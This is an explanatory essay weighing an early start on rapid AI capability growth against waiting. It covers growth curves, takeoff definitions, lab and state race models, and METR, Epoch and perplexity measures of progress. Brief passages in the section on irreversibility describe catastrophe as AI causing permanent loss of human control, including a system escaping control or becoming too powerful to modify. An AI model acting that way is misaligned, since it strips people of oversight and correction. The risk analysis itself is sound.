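# Arguments for and against an early start on exponential AI capability growth

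## What does it mean to start AI's rapid growth earlier or later?

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how soon the most capable systems should arrive. The dispute mostly concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, which is AI far beyond that level. Some developers and commentators hold that if AI capability is going to grow rapidly at some point, that growth should begin soon. An early start means building or releasing advanced systems sooner than one otherwise would, in order to bring the period of rapid growth forward. Critics reply that this also brings forward a danger nobody is ready for. Both sides rely on claims about how capability grows and how far anyone can steer it.

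### Four growth curves

Linear growth adds the same amount in every period, while exponential growth multiplies by the same factor, so its doubling time (how long the quantity takes to double) stays the same. Exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 1 percent interest grow exponentially but take about 70 years to double. Logistic growth follows an S-shaped curve, which looks exponential at first, passes an inflection point halfway up, and levels off at a ceiling. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time keeps shrinking and the formula reaches infinity at a finite date, which no real quantity can do, so the pattern must break before then.

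Here are invented examples of the four, each starting at 1.

| Curve | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, adding 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Exponential, doubling | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Logistic, ceiling of 30 | 1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 8.1 | 13.4 | 19.2 | 23.9 |
| Hyperbolic, infinite at period 7 | 1 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 7 |

Through period 3 the exponential and logistic rows differ by no more than about 7 percent, a gap that ordinary measurement error would hide. By period 6 the exponential has reached 64, while the logistic is still below 24. A logistic quantity x with ceiling K grows at the rate r·x·(1 − x/K). While x is much smaller than K, the bracket is close to 1 and the growth rate is almost r·x, as in exponential growth. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021), a paper on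 fitting such curves to data, uses the same approximation. Someone with data only through period 3 therefore cannot tell where the ceiling is, or whether there is one. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) reports that fitted S-curves tend to predict the future poorly unless the data run from before the inflection point to after it.

Slow early growth is weak evidence against an explosion later, as the hyperbolic row shows. It trails even the straight line until period 6, when both reach 7, and one period later its formula has no finite value. Its first doubling takes 3.5 periods, the next takes 1.75, and the one after that takes less than 0.9.

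"AI capability" is also not a single quantity, so the shape of its growth curve depends on what is measured. Suppose that every tenfold increase in computing power raises a test score by ten points. Exponential growth in computing power then produces linear growth in the score, and two people could correctly describe the same progress as exponential or linear, depending on which quantity they measured.

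### Timelines, speed and continuity

*Takeoff*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, distinguishes timelines from takeoff. Timelines are how long it will be until AI matches humans across most intellectual work, and takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. The distinction matters because the two can vary independently. Whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2060, superintelligence might follow within a month or only after twenty years.

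People often mean different things when they call a takeoff slow or fast. According to *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom counts decades or centuries as slow, months or years as moderate, and minutes, hours or days as fast. The textbook chapter counts months or years as slow, so two people could agree that a takeoff will last two years and still disagree about whether that is slow. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth instead, calling takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year.

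Continuity is a separate matter. A takeoff is continuous if capability rises roughly as past trends would lead one to expect, and discontinuous if it jumps. Speed and continuity combine in four ways:

- Slow and continuous: over thirty years, each generation of systems does a little more than the one before.
- Slow and discontinuous: the passage again takes thirty years, but one new training method delivers ten years of expected progress in a week.
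- Fast and continuous: AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to 100 percent in about three years, and is well beyond human level within another year. This is the researcher Tom Davidson's forecast, as the essay *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* summarises it. The essay compares it to the face of Everest, which is perfectly gradual from one millimetre to the next and no place to ski.
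- Fast and discontinuous: systems that had handled only narrow tasks suddenly acquire general reasoning, and within days they have improved themselves far past human level.

Much confusion comes from writers who say "slow" when they mean "smooth". *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well finish sooner than an abrupt one, because AI contributes to AI research throughout the process instead of only near the end.

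Even when AI capability grows smoothly, much of the growth can come near the end. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models a takeoff from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the takeoff lasts 18 months, a figure Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Capability rises without jumps, but the first half of the increase in the capability index takes about 15 months and the second half about 3.

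### What an actor can change

A developer can choose how much effort to put into research, how many chips to buy, and when to release a finished system, and it can also pause. It cannot control how hard the remaining technical problems are or what its rivals do.

That limit matters for the early-start case because no one can set takeoff speed directly. The fullest informal statement of the case is *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay reconstructing the view that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published in February 2023. One commenter objected that takeoff speed depends mostly on the technology, and that a company can mostly just make AGI come somewhat sooner. A reply defending the essay conceded that no one can straightforwardly choose a slow takeoff. An actor who wants a slower takeoff therefore has to change things it does control and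 hope that this slows takeoff. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, doubts that anyone can shift even the date of AGI very much, but thinks people may have more choice over whether to pause between having AGI and deploying it.

Pulling one of these levers can have surprisingly little effect. In Gan's model, a lab that cuts the share of its computing power devoted to capability research from 50 to 25 percent delays the end of takeoff only from 18 months to about 22. This is partly because quadrupling research computing only doubles the pace of progress in the model, so halving it cuts the pace by less than a third. The lab's stock of chips is also assumed to double every six months regardless, so a lab that goes slowly has more hardware at each later stage than it would have had if it had gone faster.

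The hardware assumption also means that a delay does not simply shift the whole growth curve later, because a lab that waits has more computing power when it resumes. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models a single lab deciding how long to wait, calls a simple shift the repeated-path benchmark: after a pause, the lab resumes with the same pace at every level of capability that it would have had anyway, only later. If computing power doubled every six months, there would be sixteen times as much of it at the end of a two-year pause as at the start. Computing power that exists, or that developers could quickly buy, but that they do not yet use for AI is called a compute overhang, and its sudden use could cause a jump in capability.

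An early start could mean that AI follows the same growth path from an earlier date. Takeoff would then last just as long, and the world would have less time to prepare for it. An early start could also change the path itself, for instance by using computing power before a reserve builds up. The argument that an early start makes growth gentler applies only in the second case.

### Who is choosing

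A company that speeds up keeps all of its commercial gain but bears only part of the risk. Gan quantifies this for three competing labs. Each will accept one more month of delay only if that month lowers cumulative hazard (the monthly danger of catastrophe, added up over the takeoff) by at least 0.083. Under a common rule aimed at their joint profit, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough. Most of the difference arises because a month's head start takes customers from rivals but gains the three labs nothing as a group. Under the common rule, capability research falls to 0.06 percent of computing power, takeoff lengthens from 18 months to 69, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 percent to 6 percent. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less, because its rivals carry on and a disaster at any lab destroys what all of them have at stake.

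These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 75 percent from the same scenario as the 18 months, then set the strength of the contest so that the labs would race at the assumed pace. The model cannot show how dangerous the real race is, but it does show how far a sensible choice for one lab can be from a sensible choice for all of them, even when everyone agrees about the danger.

States compete with other states, and the stakes include their security. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) has each country weigh its fear of catastrophe against its fear of being overtaken. When the two countries are nearly level, both may race even though both expect a mutual race to end in ruin. A front-runner that fears catastrophe and is fairly sure of winning may choose to pause. The same government could therefore have good reason to favour an early start when it is nearly level with its rival and to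 oppose one when it has a comfortable lead.

Humanity as a whole has no competitor to beat. Gan's common rule only approximates what humanity would choose, because it counts the labs' profits but leaves out customers and everyone else with something to lose. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which models a leader and a follower, gives some idea of how much joint action might help. In its model, the global probability of catastrophe is 80 percent when both race and 6.7 percent when both keep to a 24-month pause. Those figures assume an 18-month takeoff at full speed; if the takeoff lasts 36 months, the same pause leaves a 26 percent risk. Interests also differ within humanity. Bostrom points out that people who are old or seriously ill have more to gain from an early launch than people who are young and well.

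An argument that persuades one of these choosers may therefore not persuade another. "If we do not build it first, they will" is a reason for a company or a state, but not for humanity as a whole, which includes both "we" and "they".

### Four reasons and an objection

Supporters of an early start give four reasons for it:

- It makes the later growth slower, chiefly because less unused computing power has had time to accumulate.
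- It gives researchers, regulators and the public more time to learn from real and powerful systems, which teach them more than guesswork about future ones.
- It brings a lead over rivals, which matters most if today's leading developers are more cautious than those who would replace them.
- It delivers benefits, above all medical ones, to people who would otherwise die before those benefits arrived.

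These reasons depend on different facts. The medical one requires only that the launch come earlier and go well, so it holds even if starting sooner does nothing to slow takeoff. A lead is relative, so it disappears if everyone starts early at once. The claim about slower growth is the most conditional of the four. The essay on short timelines argues that a late, slow takeoff is better in the abstract than an early, slow one, but it supports starting early on the grounds that a slow takeoff is more likely if AGI comes soon.

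The common objection is that a mistake may be irreversible. Catastrophe in this debate usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control caused by AI, though some writers define it more broadly or narrowly, which changes their estimates. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* puts typical median forecasts of extinction at around 5 percent, and adopts 15 percent for a broader class of outcomes that includes permanent loss of control. Developers are used to fixing mistakes after release, as when users find a way around a language model's safeguards and the company patches the next version, but they could not fix a catastrophe of either kind. The textbook chapter on takeoff warns that a system improving fast enough could become too powerful to modify safely before anyone had written a patch. Waiting keeps the choice open, because a developer can still launch a year later but cannot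 undo the launch of a system that has escaped control.

Supporters of an early start can answer that waiting is not fully reversible either. Deaths during the delay are permanent, and if chips accumulate in the meantime, the eventual takeoff may be too abrupt to allow a second attempt. How strong this answer is depends on how fast capability is growing now and whether that growth will continue.

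## What do measurements of AI progress show?

The best-known evidence that AI capability is growing exponentially comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete, based on how long they would take a skilled person. AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, starts with the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. This means that the model succeeds about half the time at software tasks that take a person that long. The model's own working time doesn't affect the measurement and may be much shorter.

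### From task times to a doubling time

METR needs tasks that are easy enough for old models and hard enough for new ones. Its original study combined three sets of tasks, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. One contains 66 small software tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, contains problems on which most experts can make progress if they have a full eight hours. The third contains software tasks that cover much of the range in between. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long human experts take to do it, so an hour-long task counts as harder than a one-minute task whatever the two are about.

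Each model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction becomes 1/(1 + 1), so p is one half. If h is 60 minutes and β is 1, the model has an 80 percent chance of completing a 15-minute task, a 50 percent chance for a one-hour task and a 20 percent chance for a four-hour task. The curve is logistic in the logarithm of t because p depends on the ratio of t to h.

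The last step is to plot the horizons against the models' release dates, usually keeping only models that beat every earlier one, and to fit a straight line to their logarithms:

log₂ h = a + b·d

The date d is measured in years, and a base-2 logarithm rises by one each time h doubles, so the slope b is the number of doublings per year. The doubling time is 12/b months, which is about 7 months for a slope of 1.7 and 4 months for a slope of 3. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon is growing exponentially.

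*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded horizons for some well-known models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. The last two columns below come from simple arithmetic on the later values.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Doublings since the row above | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes | | |
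| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | 3.3 | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours | 2.2 | 4 months |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 2 | 3 months |

The last column is rough because a single model can be well above or below the trend. Still, it shows why published doubling times disagree, since growth looks faster the later the fit begins. METR's original estimate, based on models from 2019 to early 2025, was about 7 months. The same report noted that progress might have sped up in 2024, to a doubling every 3 to 5 months, but only six data points supported that, according to *METR Time Horizons*. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) repeated the exercise with a revised set of tasks and found doubling times of 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Later estimates are a little slower. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability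 advancing?* (UK AI Security Institute, May 2026) gives 4.2 months for a stricter version of METR's measure, and *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, June 2026) gives roughly four months.

Calling growth "exponential" says little without a doubling time, because these differences compound quickly. Three years contain about 5.1 doublings at 7 months each, which multiplies the horizon by 35. Starting from 12 hours, that leads to tasks of about 420 hours, or ten and a half working weeks. At 4 months each, three years contain nine doublings, which multiply the horizon by 512, to about 6,100 hours, or three years of full-time work. At 89 days, the factor is about 5,000 and the tasks would take a person thirty years, though this last figure is not meant as a forecast.

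### How far to trust the time horizons

METR's measurements have become less precise as models have improved. To locate a model's 50 percent point, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and others that it usually fails. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, which left few tasks that could set an upper limit on its horizon. Lee points out that the confidence interval around its 12-hour estimate runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is 13 times the lower end, a difference of nearly four doublings, or about 15 months of progress at a doubling time of 4 months. The table's apparent speed-up between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6 is well within this uncertainty.

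The problem has since grown worse. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, which it evaluated in March 2026, had a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours, and said in May that its tasks could not reliably measure longer ones. In June it said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. So the series that made exponential growth famous provides little evidence about whether that growth continued through 2026.

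A smaller uncertainty comes from the statistics. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026), METR corrected its method and cut the time horizons of recent models by up to 20 percent. A 20 percent cut is only a third of a doubling, or five to six weeks of progress at 4 months per doubling. Errors of this kind matter less for an exponential trend than a shortage of long tasks, which can hide a change in the doubling time.

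Critics also object to the 50 percent success threshold. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, argues that generative AI's main problem is reliability, which a graph based on succeeding only half the time does not address. This is a fair point about what today's models can do. If β is again assumed to be 1, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed at 80 percent of three-hour tasks, 95 percent of 38-minute tasks and 99 percent of seven-minute tasks. An employer who can't tolerate mistakes would judge the model by the seven-minute figure rather than the 12-hour one.

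But the objection matters less for the trend. As long as β stays the same, the 80 percent horizon is a quarter of the 50 percent one, so it reaches any given length two doublings later, or eight months later at four months per doubling. Reaching the same length at 99 percent would take about 26 months longer than at 50 percent. METR's published 80 percent figures are consistent with this, since they are much lower but have grown at a similar rate, as Witkin acknowledges in *Against the METR graph*. Marcus is right, however, that there are no data at 95 or 99 percent, so nobody knows whether horizons at those levels are growing at the same rate.

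Witkin's deeper complaint is that the tasks are unlike real work. A computer can score all of them automatically, none involves dealing with other agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few penalize mistakes. He also thinks METR timed too few people, and that they were too close to METR's circle to be representative.

How much this matters depends on whether the distortion is constant. If METR's human testers took twice as long as typical professionals on every task, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be unaffected. If they were slow mainly on the long tasks, the horizon would appear to grow faster than it really does. The tasks' lack of realism raises the same issue, and METR's graph cannot distinguish a constant distortion from a growing one. Messy work may simply be eight times harder than tidy work of the same length, in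 which case AI will manage it three doublings later. Or models may be improving at it more slowly, because training concentrates on tasks that a computer can check.

### An index made from many tests

Epoch AI, a research organisation, takes a broader approach. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines results from many benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. Simply averaging the scores would not work, because most models have taken only some of the tests and some tests are much harder than others. Epoch instead uses item response theory, a method that educational testers use to compare pupils who sat different exams. It assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

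score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer then searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce all the known scores at once.

Suppose α is 1 and two models score 88 percent and 50 percent on an easy benchmark. The formula puts them 2 units apart and predicts scores of about 12 percent and 2 percent on a benchmark that is 4 units harder. It can then place a third model on the same scale, even if that model has only taken the harder test. The units are set by convention. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies the same kind of model to mathematics tests, and sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to make the results comparable with the ECI.

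The record score on this index has recently risen by a fairly steady number of points a year. In Epoch AI's table, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 144.6 at the end of March 2025 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro scored 158.6 in early March 2026, an increase of about 15 points a year. The measurements are more precise than METR's. The interval for GPT-5.2 Pro runs from 153.0 to 157.2, a width equal to between three and four months of progress.

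The ECI line is straight while METR's curves upwards mostly because of the ECI's formula. The odds of a correct answer (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) equal e^(α(C − D)), so adding a fixed number of points to C multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. Going from 10 percent to 50 percent and going from 50 percent to 90 percent are equal steps on the index, because each multiplies the odds by nine. METR's formula has the same structure, with the logarithm of the horizon in place of C and the logarithm of the task length in place of D. The ECI therefore corresponds to the logarithm of a time horizon, which rises in a straight line when the horizon grows exponentially. If the ECI rises 15 points a year and the horizon doubles three times a year, one doubling corresponds to about five points.

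This explains how the two trends can be consistent with each other, but not why either is so regular. However, the rate rose in 2024 with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer.

The trend also depends on which models the analyst includes. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR investigated Anthropic in November 2026 and found that its ECI scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. That estimate includes models Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz says one could still argue from the public models alone that capability jumped once, at Claude Mythos, and that the pace did not otherwise change. Public data therefore give a partial and somewhat delayed record of how fast capability is growing.

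### How well models predict text

In November 2026 OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which argues that the best guide to AI progress is how well models predict text, a measure that involves no tasks. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released internal figures for the company's base models. A base model is one that has only been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a huge body of data.

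The measure, log-perplexity, also goes by the name cross-entropy loss:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ

N is the number of tokens in a test text, and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. If L is 0.99, perplexity is about 2.7, so the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely options. Lower values of L and perplexity are better, and a perfect predictor would have an L of zero.

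GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on OpenAI's main test set and GPT-4 about 0.91 (lower is better), according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI says its models developed transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics once they scored below 0.8. The test set is text from OpenAI's own codebase that the models had not trained on. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two joined straight lines to the scores of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

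Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the perplexity score barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Over the same period, METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, a 90-fold increase. Someone who looked only at perplexity would have concluded that progress had nearly stopped.

This is because much of the progress came after pretraining. Reasoning step by step makes a model far more capable without improving its perplexity, which is one of four weaknesses that Pachocki himself concedes, according to Mint's *Explained*. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studies reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. He estimates that ECI scores among those with equally good base models rise 52 percent as fast as the record for all downloadable reasoning models, with an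 interval of 35 to 75 percent. So roughly half of the progress did not show up in perplexity, though Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading closed models.

Scores from different developers are also hard to compare, because the developers use different training data and test sets. Even within one company, the choice of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, can change the scores. Suppose a new tokenizer cuts the same text into 10 percent fewer tokens and the model predicts the whole text as well as before. The total loss is the same but is averaged over fewer tokens, so a score of 0.91 becomes 1.01. That change is larger than the whole improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. OpenAI changed tokenizers with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published series does not correct for this.

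Perplexity also has a floor, because some of any text is impossible to predict, and nobody knows where that floor is. If it is 0.6 on OpenAI's test set, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 removes half of the remaining error. If it is 0.3, the same fall removes only a fifth. Near the floor, small gains in the score could therefore correspond to large gains in ability. Perplexity doesn't directly measure anything people want done, but Pachocki defends it on the grounds that new abilities tend to appear when it improves.

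OpenAI attributes the sudden acceleration in 2026 mainly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only partly to automation. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the acceleration may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but grants that it is possible, since OpenAI admits that its test set is small. The finding is worth taking seriously, but it rests on one company's figures and only a few months of models, so it would be a poor basis for a forecast.

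### Does capability have a natural scale?

Time horizons curve upwards, ECI scores rise in a straight line, and perplexity stayed nearly flat for years before dropping. There is a good argument that there is no fact about which of these is the true shape of AI progress.

Earthquakes of magnitude 5, 6 and 7 are evenly spaced on the magnitude scale, but each releases about 32 times as much energy as the one before. Both descriptions are correct, and a seismologist can choose between them because energy is a well-defined physical quantity. AI capability has no such definition. Tests can establish that one model is better than another, but not that it is twice as good, or that two improvements were equally large. METR's time horizons grow exponentially, but their logarithms follow a fairly straight line, much like ECI scores. Using ECI scores as exponents would turn their line into an exponential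 curve, and neither conversion adds or removes any information about the models.

Some scales look more sensible than others. If capability were measured in hours of time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 (under 5 hours) to Claude Opus 4.6 (12 hours) would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. There is also reason to expect human task times to exaggerate differences in ability. An experienced accountant might take ten minutes to reconcile a ledger that takes a beginner two hours, but few people would call the accountant twelve times as intelligent. If each small increase in difficulty multiplies the time humans need, exponential growth in the time horizon could reflect linear gains in capability.

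The argument for using hours without rescaling them is economic. Employers pay by the hour, so a model that can take on tasks twice as long might be worth about twice as much. I think this is a decent argument for treating the time horizon as a rough measure of usefulness, but it doesn't show that capability itself grows exponentially. Even for usefulness, it assumes that hours of tidy, self-contained tasks are comparable to hours of ordinary work.

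The argument also applies to the ECI. Its formula treats a rise from 10 to 50 percent as equal to a rise from 50 to 90 percent, but another S-shaped formula could fit the scores about as well and space the models differently.

### What does not depend on the scale

The findings that matter most for an early start hold on any scale. They include the order of the models and how far one developer is ahead of another in time. If a rival reaches a given score eight months after the leader, the gap is eight months whether the score is in hours, doublings or ECI points.

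Abrupt changes of pace also remain when the scale changes. Replacing a score y with any smooth, increasing function g(y) multiplies the slope at each moment by g′(y), and this factor is the same on both sides of a sudden bend. OpenAI's sevenfold change in February 2026 would therefore still be sevenfold at that moment on any other smooth scale. But the right choice of scale can turn gradual acceleration into a straight line. Sudden bends are therefore more informative than gradual curves, provided they come from the models and not from a change of tokenizer or a switch to a different kind of test.

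The most useful findings are the dates at which AI becomes able to do particular things, because these do not depend on the choice of axis used to plot progress. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5 mini* gives that model, which OpenAI released in August 2025, a score of 12 percent on the corrected version of the set, and lists the best score by any model as 100 percent.

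Giving dates also makes predictions testable. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the 50% time horizon would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in about May 2027 if it doubles every 4 months, or around April 2028 if it doubles every 7. The 12-hour estimate is uncertain, and its interval of 5 to 66 hours puts the date anywhere from July 2026 to October 2027 with a 4-month doubling time. These dates don't depend on whether the trend is plotted on a logarithmic or an ordinary scale, but they only apply to tasks like METR's.

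Perplexity is much less useful for predicting when particular abilities will arrive, because a developer could know exactly when its next model will reach a given score without knowing which abilities to prepare for. Pachocki expects new abilities to emerge as the score falls to between 0.68 and 0.7, but says OpenAI does not know what they will be. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which scores.

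How long people have to adapt depends on the time between one AI ability and the next. A week of work is 40 hours and a year is about 2,000, so the length of tasks AI can do must double about 5.6 times to go from a week to a year. If the doubling time stays constant, that would take a little over three years at 7 months per doubling, or a little under two years at 4 months.

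## Will growth stay exponential, level off or speed up?

Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on which curve the forecaster extends. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) extends a seven-month doubling time to 2030 and projects AI roughly 5,000 times as capable as GPT-4. But if the same measurements come from the middle of an S-curve, AI will never manage tasks more than twice as long as it could at the midpoint. If AI is speeding up its own development, it could reach the projected level well before 2030.

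The debate over an early start depends on whether growth stays exponential, levels off or speeds up, because starting early can only bring forward growth that is still to come. If growth speeds up, people would also have less time to adapt between one stage and the next.

### The case that growth is levelling off

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, took the 15 record-setting models in METR's original data, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They fitted a logistic curve to the models' time horizons:

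h = γ / (1 + e^(−(δ₁·d + δ₂)))

Here h is the time horizon, d is the release date, γ is the ceiling, and δ₁ and δ₂ set how steep the curve is and when it rises. The best fit had its inflection on 6 June 2025. In that fit, the time horizon was already gaining hours more slowly than at its peak rate when the paper came out in February 2026. METR had also tried a logistic curve, but its inflection was far in the future.

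The result depends on how one measures error. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in the horizon itself, while METR's exponential fit minimises the squared error in its logarithm. Suppose a curve predicts one minute for an early model whose real horizon is six seconds, and 139 minutes for a recent model whose real horizon is 160 minutes. The early prediction is ten times too high, but its squared error is only 0.8, against 441 for the recent one. On a logarithmic scale, the early prediction is off by 3.3 doublings and the recent one by a fifth of a doubling, so the early error has far more influence on the fit.

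With squared error on raw horizons, the last few models determine the shape of the fitted curve. Horizons have risen almost linearly since September 2024, which the middle of a logistic curve matches well. Logarithmic error gives equal weight to the years when horizons went from seconds to minutes, and the exponential fits well by that measure, with an R² of 0.98. Logarithmic error seems the better choice because the uncertainty in METR's estimates grows with the horizon, so a miss of 20 minutes on a recent model may be mostly noise.

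The paper's more interesting model has two parts. It treats an AI system's horizon as the product of its base capability and a boost from reasoning:

h = γ₁ · b(d) · (1 + γ₂ · r(d))

Base capability (b) and reasoning (r) each follow a logistic curve in the release date, with r set to zero for models that do not reason step by step. Ge and colleagues multiply the parts because reasoning is useless without a strong base model and makes a strong one much better. Their fit puts the inflection point at 21 November 2024 for base capability and 6 June 2026 for reasoning.

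They also prove a theorem about several technologies that multiply in this way, each with its own S-curve and with the inflections evenly spaced. Before the first inflection, the product grows exponentially. The growth rate falls each time one technology levels off, and after the last inflection the product levels off too. Growth that looks like a single exponential could therefore come from a series of S-curves, in which case it would continue only while new ones arrive.

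The paper compares its curves by their mean squared error on the 15 models used to fit them:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 |
| Two-part model with logistic parts | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model with flexible splines | 512 |
| Two-part model with exponential parts | 2,875 |

The last row shows that these numbers are weak evidence about the shape of growth. A two-part exponential can reproduce a single exponential exactly if the reasoning boost is set to zero, yet its error is more than eight times that of METR's curve. This can happen because Ge and colleagues fitted the two-part models to successes and failures on individual tasks, and the other two curves to the horizons. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair, that their models have more parameters, and that they did not test any of the curves on AI models left out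 of the fit.

Their claims vary in strength. In the abstract, they deny that the data support exponential growth, and they titled the version for ICML, a machine-learning conference, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*. But in the body of the February paper, they call continued exponential growth plausible and say a plateau deserves equal attention. The evidence supports only this weaker claim.

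### How the logistic fits have fared since

A logistic curve levels off at twice its value at the inflection, so the single-logistic fit is easy to test. GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 3 hours, came out two months after the fitted inflection in June 2025. The curve should have been no higher than 3 hours at the inflection, so its ceiling is at most about 6 hours. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, is 12 hours, although the bottom of its interval (5 hours) is just under the ceiling. A month later, METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

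The single logistic has almost certainly failed, although the comparison is imperfect. Ge and colleagues used METR's original 170 tasks, and METR has since moved to a revised suite of 228. But the change of tasks would have to have inflated the measured horizons by a factor of more than 2.5 for Mythos Preview to fall under the ceiling.

The two-part model needs a separate test because its reasoning component does not reach its inflection point until June 2026. Its projections stay close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flatten, so earlier results cannot distinguish the two. Those results can still show that both projections were too low. Doubling every seven months from GPT-5's time horizon of 3 hours gives about 6 hours in March 2026, when Mythos Preview had already reached at least 16 hours.

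It is still unclear whether growth will plateau. Reasoning can at most double its contribution after its inflection in June 2026, and base capability, which is already past its inflection, will less than double from here. Together they allow less than a fourfold rise. If the curve stood at about 8 hours in June 2026, as the seven-month trend implies, it must level off below 32 hours.

METR's older tasks could not test that, but in November 2026 it added tasks that take people far longer. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), found some capabilities still growing exponentially, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). That counts against an early plateau, though less than six months had passed since the predicted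 inflection.

### Which curves predict models they have not seen

In April 2026, Epoch AI made a stricter comparison of eight curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. It fitted each curve to the AI models released up to a given date, measured how well the curve predicted the next six months, then added another model and repeated this. It tested the curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index built from WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems.

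The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration since 2023. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all others, predicted those three best overall. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. For the time horizon, this means a switch from one exponential to a steeper one. But curves that keep accelerating did about as well on some of the measures, and Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate.

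On WeirdML V2, a single straight line gave the best predictions. In this test, models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools, and developers have not focused on this setting in recent training. The test also has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which may be too little data to reveal a bend in the trend.

The comparison is good evidence that progress sped up when reasoning models arrived. But none of the eight candidates was an S-curve, so it provides little evidence about whether a ceiling is near. Epoch AI and Ge et al. agree that reasoning drove the recent surge. They leave open whether another advance of the same size will follow, and that can't be determined from past release dates.

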